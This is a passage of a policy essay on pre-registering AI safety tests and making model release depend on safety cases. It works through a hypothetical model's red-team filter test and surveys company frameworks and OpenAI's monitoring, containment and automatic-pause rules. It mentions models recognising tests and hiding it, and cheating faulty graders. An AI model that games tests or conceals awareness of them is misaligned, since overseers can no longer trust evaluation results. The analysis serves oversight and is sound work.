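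The two groups of papers may also have had different kinds of authors. Chambers and Tzavella note that researchers who are sure of publication may test riskier ideas, and that the format may attract people who were already careful. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) partly addressed this by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses than the ordinary papers did, but O'Mahony also leaves the cause open.

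Parapsychology studies alleged powers such as telepathy. If these powers don't exist, about 5% of honest tests should still look positive by chance at the usual standard of significance. *Registered reports*, a 2019 analysis of early parapsychology papers, found significant results in 8.4% of the 131 tests in registered papers and 28.4% of the 232 tests in the others. Only the figure for registered papers is statistically compatible with chance alone.

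Pre-registration seems to have less effect without a journal's promise to publish. In 193 pre-registered psychology studies, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies that weren't pre-registered. The pre-registered studies did have larger samples.

AI developers would be closer to this weaker arrangement. A journal can remove the penalty for a disappointing result, but nobody can promise a company that it will be able to sell its model whatever the tests show. A company that registers a claim therefore still has a reason to reinterpret the plan later, so someone else has to be able to hold it to the original.

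### What a developer would fix in advance

AI safety tests also differ from drug trials in who benefits from carelessness. A careless drug trial tends to miss a real benefit, which disappoints its sponsor, whereas a careless test for a dangerous ability tends to miss the ability, which suits the developer. An AI developer therefore has to register how hard it will look for the ability as well as what it will count as evidence of it.

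Here is how Heron's makers could fill in the eight entries that matter most.

| What to fix | Heron's entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For customers using the company's servers, fewer than 1% of serious attempts to get a working attack succeed, over any number of conversations | Narrowing the claim after an attack works |
| Model version | The version that finishes training on 30 April, with the filter planned for launch | Testing one version and selling a more dangerous one |
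| Tests | 300 attempts, ten by each of thirty outside testers, each starting from a different idea | Picking easy attacks, or citing another test |
| Effort | Up to four hours for each attempt, with ordinary hacking tools | Giving up early |
| Threshold | No successful attack | Deciding later that two are acceptable |
| Analysis | Every attempt counts, and an unclear result counts as a success for the attacker | Leaving out awkward results |
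| Judges | Two engineers at an outside firm, who try each attack on a practice network | Dismissing a working attack as unrealistic |
| Consequence | The launch waits until the company has changed the filter and passed 300 new attempts | Launching anyway with a better explanation |

The model version is hard to register in March because Heron doesn't exist yet. The company can register a rule for choosing the version, then file a digital fingerprint of the model and filter before testing begins. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to identify the exact version tested and the safeguards that were active. They also ask for an estimate of how the tested version differs in ability from any other version the developer later sells.

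Registering only the name of a well-known test is not enough either, because a company could still choose the instructions, tools or scoring rule that gives the result it wants. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In about half of the cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold.

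Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full abilities, for example with better instructions, extra tools or a program that lets the model work in steps. According to McCaslin and colleagues, some of these techniques can raise a model's scores to rival those of significantly larger models. Their invented example of a good report has six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on elicitation. A developer can register a minimum effort like this, along with the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. It needn't put as much effort into every early check. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a list of good practices for AI companies, accepts easier tests and weaker elicitation as long as the developer is running the full test well by the time a model becomes dangerous.

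Outside judges need enough access to do the job. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. The plan should therefore specify what access and information the judges will receive and how long they will have. Otherwise the company could keep its promise to use outside judges but give them too little time or information to do the work properly.

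Some of these commitments already exist. METR found that nine of twelve companies' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities. But a threshold settles only part of the plan in advance, unless the company also specifies which test it will use and how much effort it will put into testing.

### Where to keep the plan and how to change it

The developer needs to store the plan where it can't change it unnoticed. A public repository that records when each file arrived is the simplest choice, because any outsider can later compare the plan with the results. But if the full plan for Heron were public, attackers would learn which tricks the company expects, so some of it may have to stay private. McCaslin and colleagues also accept a plan shared with a credible third party. In their example, an invented developer sends its conditions for a higher risk rating to the British and American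 government institutes for AI testing before it runs the tests.

A company could instead publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed plan and release the text later, but it might have sealed five plans and then released only the most convenient one. A registry could prevent this by giving each model a single numbered entry. *AI Model Registries* (2024) presents registries of AI models as a foundation for AI governance, and such a registry could also hold test plans. The registry of approved safety cases that Lee and colleagues propose could hold them too, if it accepted documents before approval.

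Readers should check both that a registry entry exists and when it was made. Many of the older heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov only after their results had come out.

Sometimes a developer has a good reason to change the plan. Suppose Heron's testing software crashes on 12 May and loses 20 attempts. The company can repeat them, but the log should give the old and new wording, the reason, the date, who approved the change, and which results that person had already seen. A reader can trust a change made before testing much more than one made by a manager who knew that the last two attacks had worked. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) likewise allows developers to change their interpretation when new factors come to light, provided they acknowledge the change.

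### Heron's plan, worked through

Heron's makers file the plan shown in the table on 2 March and the fingerprint on 30 April. The testers start work in May.

The claim determines how many attempts the test needs. A filter that misses 1% of attempts has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300 in a test, if the attempts are independent. So if a filter misses none of 300 attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 1%. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound.

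Even a good filter, one that misses one attempt in a thousand, would fail this test about 26% of the time. The company could allow one successful attack, but it would then need 473 attempts to support the same claim. It has to choose between the two tests before testing starts. If one of 300 attempts succeeds, the company can't then decide that this is good enough, because the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 1.6%, which is too high to support the claim it registered.

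Repeating the test causes a similar problem. If the filter misses exactly 1% of attempts, each new set of 300 attempts has a 4.9% chance of showing no misses by luck. A company that can run up to five sets and report only one with no misses has a 22% chance of getting such a set without improving the filter. The plan should therefore allow another set only after a real change to the filter, and the company should publish the results of every set.

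Choosing among different tests is even more dangerous. Suppose the company has five tests for whether Heron is dangerous, and each passes a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that a dangerous model fails all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A company that can cite whichever test the model passes therefore has a 41% chance of being able to call a dangerous model safe.

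Registration fixes this because the company has to choose the rule in advance. In the next table, each test also has an assumed 10% chance of wrongly failing a safe model.

| Rule for passing | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a safe model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five, chosen afterwards | 41% | 0.001% |
| One test, named in advance | 10% | 10% |
| At least four of the five | 0.05% | 8% |
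| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

On these figures, requiring four passes out of five is better than relying on one named test, because it leads to fewer mistakes of both kinds. Requiring all five hardly reduces the danger further in absolute terms, but would hold back a safe model 41% of the time.

All of this depends on the tests being independent, but real tests often share a weakness. If the same instructions fail to bring out Heron's abilities in all five tests, a dangerous model that passes one will pass the rest. In that extreme case, its chance of passing is 10% under every rule in the table. Registration stops the company from picking its favourite result, but it doesn't provide a test without the shared weakness.

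The 300 attempts have the same weakness. Each tester makes ten, and if success depends mostly on the tester's skill, ten attempts by one person may provide little more information than one. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as thirty independent attempts, and the upper bound is nearer 10% than 1%. The company could register a plan with more testers making fewer attempts each. It also has to assume that the testers resemble real attackers and that the judges recognise every attack that works.

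Heron may not be safe even if the result is correct. An attacker who tries 100 times against a filter that misses 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Because pre-registration fixes the claim, the directors would need to ask in March whether 1% per attempt is low enough, or whether the claim should be about persistent attackers instead.

### Who has proposed this for AI

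Proposals to pre-register AI evaluations are few and recent. Most deal with test design and give less attention to the safety claim the test supports or the decision that follows from it.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects ways to make tests of general-purpose AI more reliable, drawing on fields such as statistics, psychology and biology. Its checklist includes registering the analysis, according to McCaslin and colleagues, whose STREAM followed that August. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step guide, Carro, Burnell and colleagues tell evaluators to submit their protocol to a time-stamped repository after planning the project. The guide's contributors include staff of the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for such models, so the idea has at least reached people close to a regulator.

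STREAM connects registration more directly to risk. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. To meet STREAM's minimum standard, a developer must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about a model's risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered in advance how it would interpret that evidence. In STREAM's example, a model moves to a higher risk rating if it meets three of five conditions, one of which is that red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time. But because STREAM is a standard for reporting tests, on a literal reading a company could earn full credit without registering anything, as long as it said so.

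*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (March 2026) applied the idea to checkpoints that an AI system has to pass. Its registered plan for evaluating those checkpoints covers the outcomes, sampling, labelling rules and analysis, to stop anyone from adjusting a threshold until the checkpoints look effective. The plan also makes explicit the trade-off between blocking safe systems and letting risky ones through. The paper reports no results from carrying out the plan, so it shows how to write such a plan but not whether one works.

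The most detailed list comes from Reuel and colleagues, who reviewed 52 papers on AI evaluation in June 2026 and extracted 730 recommendations. Their checklist covers whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before they finished building it, and which results would trigger an action such as halting a release. It also covers how evaluators will handle multiple comparisons and the temptation to stop testing at a convenient moment. The checklist is close to the plan for Heron.

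Their working system covers much less than the checklist. It draws on published results, so it leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. Of the published results they catalogued, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Pre-registration would help little if companies kept reporting this way, since a reader can't check whether a company followed its plan without knowing how it ran the test.

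*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that companies test earlier in development and try to forecast what future models will be able to do. A company could register these forecasts along with its test plan. If Heron then turned out far more capable than predicted, the directors would have reason to distrust other assumptions they had made in March.

### Objections, and what the remedies cost

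A test that looks hard may be easy two months later. Most of Anthropic's tests for whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher had become too easy for it. A company would learn little if it had to keep using an outdated test, but if it were free to replace the test, it could choose a more flattering one. The best remedy is to register the rule for replacing tests too. For example, an outside firm could keep harder tests in reserve and introduce them if an older model already scores above 80%.

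The company should also be free to add tests after seeing a result, as long as an added test can only make the verdict worse, so that a good score on it could not cancel a bad score on a registered test. OpenAI did something similar when it built a second hacking test for GPT-6 Astra. This would mean more work and more false alarms, because the company would pay for reserve tests it may never use, and each additional test would give a safe model another chance to fail.

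Developers can't register a test for a danger they haven't foreseen. Registration might even make such dangers easier to miss if staff worked through the registered tests and ignored everything else. Psychology's registered reports allow unplanned analyses if they are labeled as such. AI developers could go further by registering a period of unplanned testing, such as two weeks in which skilled people look for anything alarming, and naming someone who can stop the release if they find it.

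That person would have to rely on judgment, which would make the process less predictable. The search also takes time, may find nothing, and would still leave some assumptions untested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises that many safety cases rely on. One is that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see warning signs before dangerous abilities develop. A developer can register both premises and what would count against them, but the premises could still be false.

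**Models may recognise tests.** Publishing the plan could make this more likely, because the text might end up in the model's training data. The company should therefore keep the exact test questions with a third party and publish only a fingerprint. Reuel and colleagues' checklist calls for checks on whether a model recognises an evaluation. A developer can also register those checks and the point at which it will stop treating good behaviour as evidence. For instance, the company could agree in advance that if Heron appears to recognise more than 5% of the tests, it will disregard all of Heron's clean results and test the model on tasks copied from ordinary use.

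Realistic tasks are expensive to build, and copying customers' work raises privacy problems. The company might also discard every result and have no evidence left for its claim a week before launch. This would be inconvenient, but the directors would know how little evidence they had. The check may also miss a model that recognises tests and hides the fact, so a registered limit of 5% offers less protection as models become better at concealment.

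**A developer can register easy claims.** Heron's makers could promise that the filter will stop a customer who simply asks for "an attack on a hospital", pass the test, and then point to their perfect record. A time stamp doesn't prevent this. Registered reports deal with the problem by having reviewers judge the plan before anyone collects data, and AI developers could ask outside reviewers to do the same. The reviewers should check that the claim covers the people and uses that made the model dangerous.

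They could also require a trial of the test itself. Before testing Heron, the company would secretly alter a copy of the filter so that it let through about three in every hundred attacks. If the testers made 300 attempts on the altered copy, the chance that none would succeed is about one in ten thousand. If none did, the testers probably weren't trying hard enough or the judges were missing successes, so a clean result on the real filter would be very weak evidence that it blocks attacks.

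This trial would take up to 1,200 hours of testers' time on top of the 1,200 already planned. Good reviewers are scarce, and they would need access to confidential information months before launch. They might also disagree with the company about which claim matters, and that would delay the work further. But an argument over whether a claim is too easy is much less disruptive in March than in June, when the company has a finished model and customers waiting for it.

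## Making release depend on the claims

Under Heron's registered plan, the launch must wait if an attack works, but somebody has to refuse to launch, and the rest of the company has to accept the refusal. AI companies have made public promises of this kind since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Most are if-then commitments, in which the company promises that if a model can do some dangerous thing, it will take a stated precaution before going further.

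### From a test result to an action

Suppose Heron's makers promise that if Heron can help an amateur break into a practice network, they won't release it to customers until a filter blocks such requests. This promise has a trigger, a required action and a deadline. People could still disagree about whether the amateur succeeded and whether the filter is good enough.

The promise also needs to cover the case where nobody can tell whether Heron is safe. For example, a fault might destroy half the test results a week before the launch. An if-then commitment would still allow the launch, because nobody has shown that Heron is dangerous. If release depends on a safety case, the launch has to wait, because the top claim has lost its support. A company can narrow the difference by treating a doubtful result as a bad one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

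In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve companies' policies included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR used a version of Anthropic's policy that Anthropic replaced two months later.

### The gates at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its four triggers are help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, heavy reliance on AI systems that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. For each trigger, Anthropic lists what it will do and, separately, what it recommends for every frontier developer.

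The recommendations are stricter. Once AI can replace or dramatically speed up a top research team, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious staff with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all its critical AI development work, assess its models' behaviour, improve its own attack testing, and publish the findings in risk reports that at least one outsider reviews. Anthropic could carry out this whole plan without having a strong argument that its models are safe.

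Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". In an appendix to the policy, the company commits to staying in line with them only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. The decision to go ahead belongs mainly to the chief executive and the safety officer who approve the risk report.

OpenAI's release condition is firmer on paper. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, the same condition also applies during development. The company's leadership makes the final decision after advice from senior staff on the Safety Advisory Group.

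OpenAI also has an exception for competition. The Decoder reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI announced this, it promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

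Google DeepMind's triggers are "critical capability levels", which METR quotes from version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. Google works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low or medium resources would add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Under the framework, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. In the February 2025 version, Google also warned that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

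All three companies therefore have an exception that depends on what their rivals do. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a second can relax its own rules in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which would at least make such a chain visible.

The law adds some force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their own framework, so a company that breaks its framework may also break the law, although it can rewrite the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI also handle legal compliance in separate documents, so a regulator may be unable to enforce the promises these companies are best known for.

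### How the promises changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their promises several times, in some cases when a model was close to a threshold. The earlier wording comes from OpenAI's original framework of December 2023, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic's dated log of revisions.

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing interval, October 2024 | Three months | Six months |
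| OpenAI's rule for release, April 2025 | Risk must be "medium" or lower after safeguards | At the High level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI's rule for further development, April 2025 | Risk must be "high" or lower after safeguards | At the Critical level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Anthropic's rule for release, February 2026 | The model is far enough below the next threshold, or the required safeguards are in place | Anthropic carries out its own plan; the stricter standards are recommendations for the whole industry |
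| Anthropic's threshold for automated research, February to July 2026 | A model can "fully automate entry-level AI research work" | Models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
| Anthropic's upper threshold for weapons, February to July 2026 | A model substantially helps "moderately resourced state programs" | A model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for novel weapons |

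The threshold for automated research is the most awkward of these. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case for a model that crossed it, identifying the main risks from models with goals of their own and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The new policy took effect 14 days later. Its threshold is much harder to reach, because a company can automate all its entry-level research long before it can do without its research staff.

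Anthropic kept much of the old duty in another form. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it now publishes regular risk reports whether or not a model crosses a threshold. But it gave up the promise to have certain protections in place before going further. That promise already had an exception, because version 2.2 let a company that couldn't add the safeguards at once reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" in the meantime.

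Anthropic made some of the revisions because it had learned more. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that one round of tests had been three days late and that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The policy also required a safety margin, defined as a sixfold scale-up, that nobody knew how to measure with confidence. Keeping that requirement would not have protected anyone, because nobody could carry it out. The three-day delay is a weaker reason for doubling the interval between tests, although Anthropic also argued that rushing tests makes them worse.

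Anthropic justified its February 2026 rewrite mainly by pointing to its rivals' behaviour. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. That makes the change look less like an excuse for a particular launch, but it also means that Anthropic dropped the promise before it had been tested. Anthropic could have kept the promise and added an exception that would apply only if a pause would actually hand the lead to a less careful developer.

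GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It welcomed the risk reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It also feared that other companies would use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments without adequate measures to compensate. Honesty matters in practice because a government that believes companies have bound themselves may see less need for a law.

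### Telling a justified revision from a moved goalpost

A company moves the goalposts when it revises its rules so that a particular model will pass. Outsiders can't observe that purpose, but the company can remove most of the benefit by judging every model under the rules that applied when its testing began. After a revision, it should also publish the verdicts on the next two models under both the old and new rules. If the verdicts agree, the revision has not yet made a difference. If a model passes only under the new rules, the company has to explain why the old rules were wrong about that model.

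Readers can apply a rougher test themselves by asking whether the stated reason would have been just as good if no model had been near the threshold. The argument that the safety margin can't be measured passes easily. Anthropic's argument about rivals also passes, since it applies at any level of ability. But that argument supports weakening the required response, and doesn't explain why the trigger for automated research should move from entry-level work to the work of the whole research staff. To justify that change, Anthropic would need evidence that the lower level is less dangerous than it once thought.

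Opus 4.6 meets the first half of the rule, because Anthropic judged it under the old threshold before changing the policy. The rule is harder to meet for later models, but Anthropic could still publish whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would have crossed the old threshold.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision came 16 months before Astra approached the Critical level, so OpenAI is unlikely to have written it for that model. The revision did replace a named limit with a judgement that safeguards are sufficient, though the old ratings also depended on judgement. The next revision deserves more suspicion because OpenAI will be writing rules for models it already has. It announced in August 2026, when Astra was already close to the highest level, that it would change the framework to cover training and to suit more capable models.

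Stricter rules need less scrutiny, but a single revision can tighten one rule and loosen another, so readers should compare the versions clause by clause. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up copies of its minor revisions.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. They would require the documentation partway through training, when the company can still change what it rewards, rather than at the end.

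The safety case has to cover three layers of protection:

- **Training.** Staff and automated tools check the data and adjust the graders, which are the programs that score the model's answers. AI agents look for faulty exercises that a model could cheat at. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adapts its behaviour to them.
- **Containment.** The company secures both the sealed environment in which the model works and the research systems around it, and has people attack them continually to find weaknesses. It keeps records of what models do in training, testing and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
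- **Monitoring.** The system has to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour. Each high-priority alert has a deadline, and the training run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

Once the case is finished, another member of staff looks for gaps in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. This addresses the problem Leveson described by giving one person the job of showing that the system is unsafe. It would work best if the dissenter could run tests, because someone who can only read the case may find flaws in the reasoning but won't learn that four of the thirty testers gave up early.

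The case and the dissent then go to a group of senior leaders that includes a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three leaders would object to a bad safety case half the time and to a good one 10% of the time, all independently. Letting any one of them stop the run would block 88% of bad cases and 27% of good ones, while requiring two to agree would block 50% of bad cases and about 3% of good ones. A company that expects to delay more than a quarter of its good runs will be under pressure to choose leaders who seldom object.

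The leaders are also unlikely to be independent, because they read the same case, know the same launch date and work for the same chief executive. If the wish to avoid trouble cut each one's chance of objecting to a bad case from 50% to 20%, the three together would block 49% of bad cases, slightly fewer than the majority did before.

The guidelines make the senior leader of each run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in the leader's performance review. That gives leaders a reason to take the work seriously, but if the review only counts incidents, it also gives them a reason to record fewer. It would be safer to reward leaders for faults their teams find and report, and to penalise them for faults that someone else finds later.

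The approval is meant to be temporary. If staff learn of something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they have to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs. The board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check whether its claims are true.

After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by changing parts of the training or rerunning it from an earlier point. Staff could request the original records. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions when the investigation ended.

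### How an unanswered alert becomes a pause

OpenAI had introduced an earlier version of the alert rule in August. Small programs check the model's internal activity each time it produces a word fragment, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

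The September guidelines improve on this by making the pause automatic, since tired people at three in the morning may hesitate to stop an expensive run. But they may be weaker in another respect. As 卜 describes the rule, training pauses if nobody *acknowledges* the alert in time, so an engineer could acknowledge it within a minute and then investigate for two days while training continues. Under the August rule, the run could go on only if the teams had shown that the alarm was false. A good gate would combine the two by pausing the run automatically unless the teams had documented that the alarm was false.

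In November, OpenAI added faster controls. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a monitor that automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. Stopping a job within 35 seconds saves little time if people still need up to an hour to receive an alert and decide what to do.

### What is in force and what is an aim

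Under the approach OpenAI described in November, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. Staff use therefore has its own review, which Heron's programmers did not have. OpenAI had already used a similar check for Astra. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, describes an alignment test that the model had to take before OpenAI allowed its broader internal use.

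| Measure at OpenAI | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | In force since April 2025 |
| Monitoring of tool use in training and tests, with a 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts | In force since August 2026 |
| Alignment test before broader internal use | In force for Astra by September 2026 |
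| Training without live internet access, and the 35-second stop | In force by November 2026 |
| Review before each move from research to staff use to release | In force by November 2026 |
| Safety documentation, dissent reports, vetoes and performance reviews for training runs | OpenAI was putting them into practice in September |
| A written framework that codifies these practices | In preparation in September |
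| Full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power | An aim |

The vetoes and dissent reports are the measures that would let someone stop a run over the training team's objections, and they were less firmly established than the technical controls. OpenAI could show that they work by publishing the number of dissent reports and vetoes each year, without describing the models involved.

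### Who can say no without penalty

A veto is of little use if using it ends a person's career. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, safety staff Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni wrote to the company's board safety committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warns that former colleagues have become afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the safety case programme. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had worked on tests of alignment and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable.

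The letter does not quote the company's grounds for the dismissals, but the three deny several accusations they understood to be circulating. They write that they did not leak information about new, harder-to-monitor model designs to a news outlet, and that the leak damaged their own work. They believe their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. They say Korbak was working under rules the company was still writing, and Balesni acted with the knowledge of board members and senior executives. They also say Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

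This is one side of an employment dispute, and outsiders can't settle it. A company may have to dismiss people who mishandle confidential information, even if they do valuable safety work. Nothing in the letter suggests that Wang lost her job for objecting to a particular safety case. But, as Korbak and colleagues write, everyone "is left guessing where the line is". The next person asked to write a dissent report will probably know that a leader of the programme was dismissed abruptly, but not exactly why.

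They ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. OpenAI announced the first embedded assessments in November, with METR among the assessors, so the dismissals did not end that collaboration. Clear rules on outside contact would help OpenAI too, since it could then show that it dismissed someone for a breach rather than for dissent.

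Reorganisations can weaken a release gate even if nobody loses a job. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the preparedness team as the third safety group that OpenAI has taken apart, after those for superalignment and AGI readiness. In July 2026, the company moved its safety work back into research, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Combining safety and research can be reasonable, because safety staff who sit with researchers hear about problems earlier. But if the head of safety answers to the head of research, two of the vetoes may no longer be independent.

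Anthropic has taken a more formal approach to the same problem. In March 2026, it published a new version of its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting those who report them. The new version gave staff more ways to report, including informal enquiries about whether something counts as a breach. But the protection covers reports that Anthropic broke its own rules, so somebody who thinks a permitted launch is too dangerous may have no breach to report. From April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also request outside reviews of risk reports and had to approve the reviewers, which gives staff with such concerns at least one body outside management to turn to.

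### Gates held by outsiders

If employees can't safely refuse, someone outside the company could control the release. In September, Lehane called on Congress to require common tests, independent assessment and incident reporting, and to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The rules would apply only to the few well-resourced companies at the frontier. Lehane also endorsed a California bill, SB 813, that would let the state designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks.

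Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, responded that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. A large company can afford tests and audits more easily than a small competitor. Limiting the rules to the frontier partly answers that objection. Whether a company's proposal would let an assessor block a launch is more informative, because independent assessment on its own may produce only another report for the company's leaders to consider.

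*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, goes further. It would have American government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and agencies would publish them within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon staff do in weapons factories, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Because the agencies would set the levels, a company could no longer raise a threshold as its model approached it. The agencies would have to keep the levels up to date, though. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and at least two of those revisions reworded a threshold.

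The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a voluntary programme on 12 October to help developers establish good practice that could later inform formal standards. AISI states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It can improve what goes into a safety case, but it would have no power to reject one.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. It has not specified the first threshold or what evidence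 would pass the monitoring check. Shared limits would address Anthropic's argument about rivals, because no company would fall behind by stopping where all the others had to stop. But the companies would need to agree on who reads the evidence and who can order a halt.

The same day, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argued against relying on such gates at all. Westover thinks a gate at deployment acts too late, because thieves can steal a dangerous model or the methods behind it before the company releases anything. Westover compares relying on such a gate to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. OpenAI's September guidelines meet part of this objection by putting a gate inside training and requiring a case for containment, but they don't address the theft of research ideas.

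Westover's second objection is more serious. Like Long, Westover thinks the science behind such safety cases is missing, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. Companies could then carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. Strict auditors would block release because the science is missing, so the objection depends on a prediction that auditors will yield to the pressure. The history of the Nimrod makes that prediction plausible.

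As a stopgap, Westover would prefer limits that need no safety case, such as a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research, or a cap on the computing power companies use for it. An inspector can check a model's age far more easily than its alignment. These limits would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, and companies would dispute what counts as AI research. Such limits could still work alongside safety cases, with a fixed limit providing more time and a safety case determining what happens afterward.

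### A sample gate clause

Heron's makers could adopt the following clause before training starts.

1. Three gates control Heron: one before any reinforcement learning run starts or continues, one before staff use the model, and one before anyone outside the company does. Each gate stays closed until the conditions in this clause open it.
2. The safety case must cover the step in question, and the model must have passed the tests registered for that step.
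3. A person whom the outside examiner chooses writes a dissent report. This person gets at least ten working days, access to the model and all the test results, including failures.
4. The head of research, the head of safety and the outside examiner must each sign. Any of them can refuse, and nobody in the company can overrule a refusal.
5. The company may not dismiss, demote or reassign a signatory or dissenter within two years of an objection unless the board's safety committee agrees in writing.
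6. If the teams on duty have not shown within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the job stops automatically. It restarts only when the head of safety signs a written explanation.
7. An approval expires after 90 days, or at once if the model, its tools, its users or its safeguards change in a way the safety case does not cover.
8. A revision that makes this clause easier to satisfy applies only to models whose training begins after the company publishes it.

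People who wanted to launch anyway would look for ways around it.

| Evasion | How it might look | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
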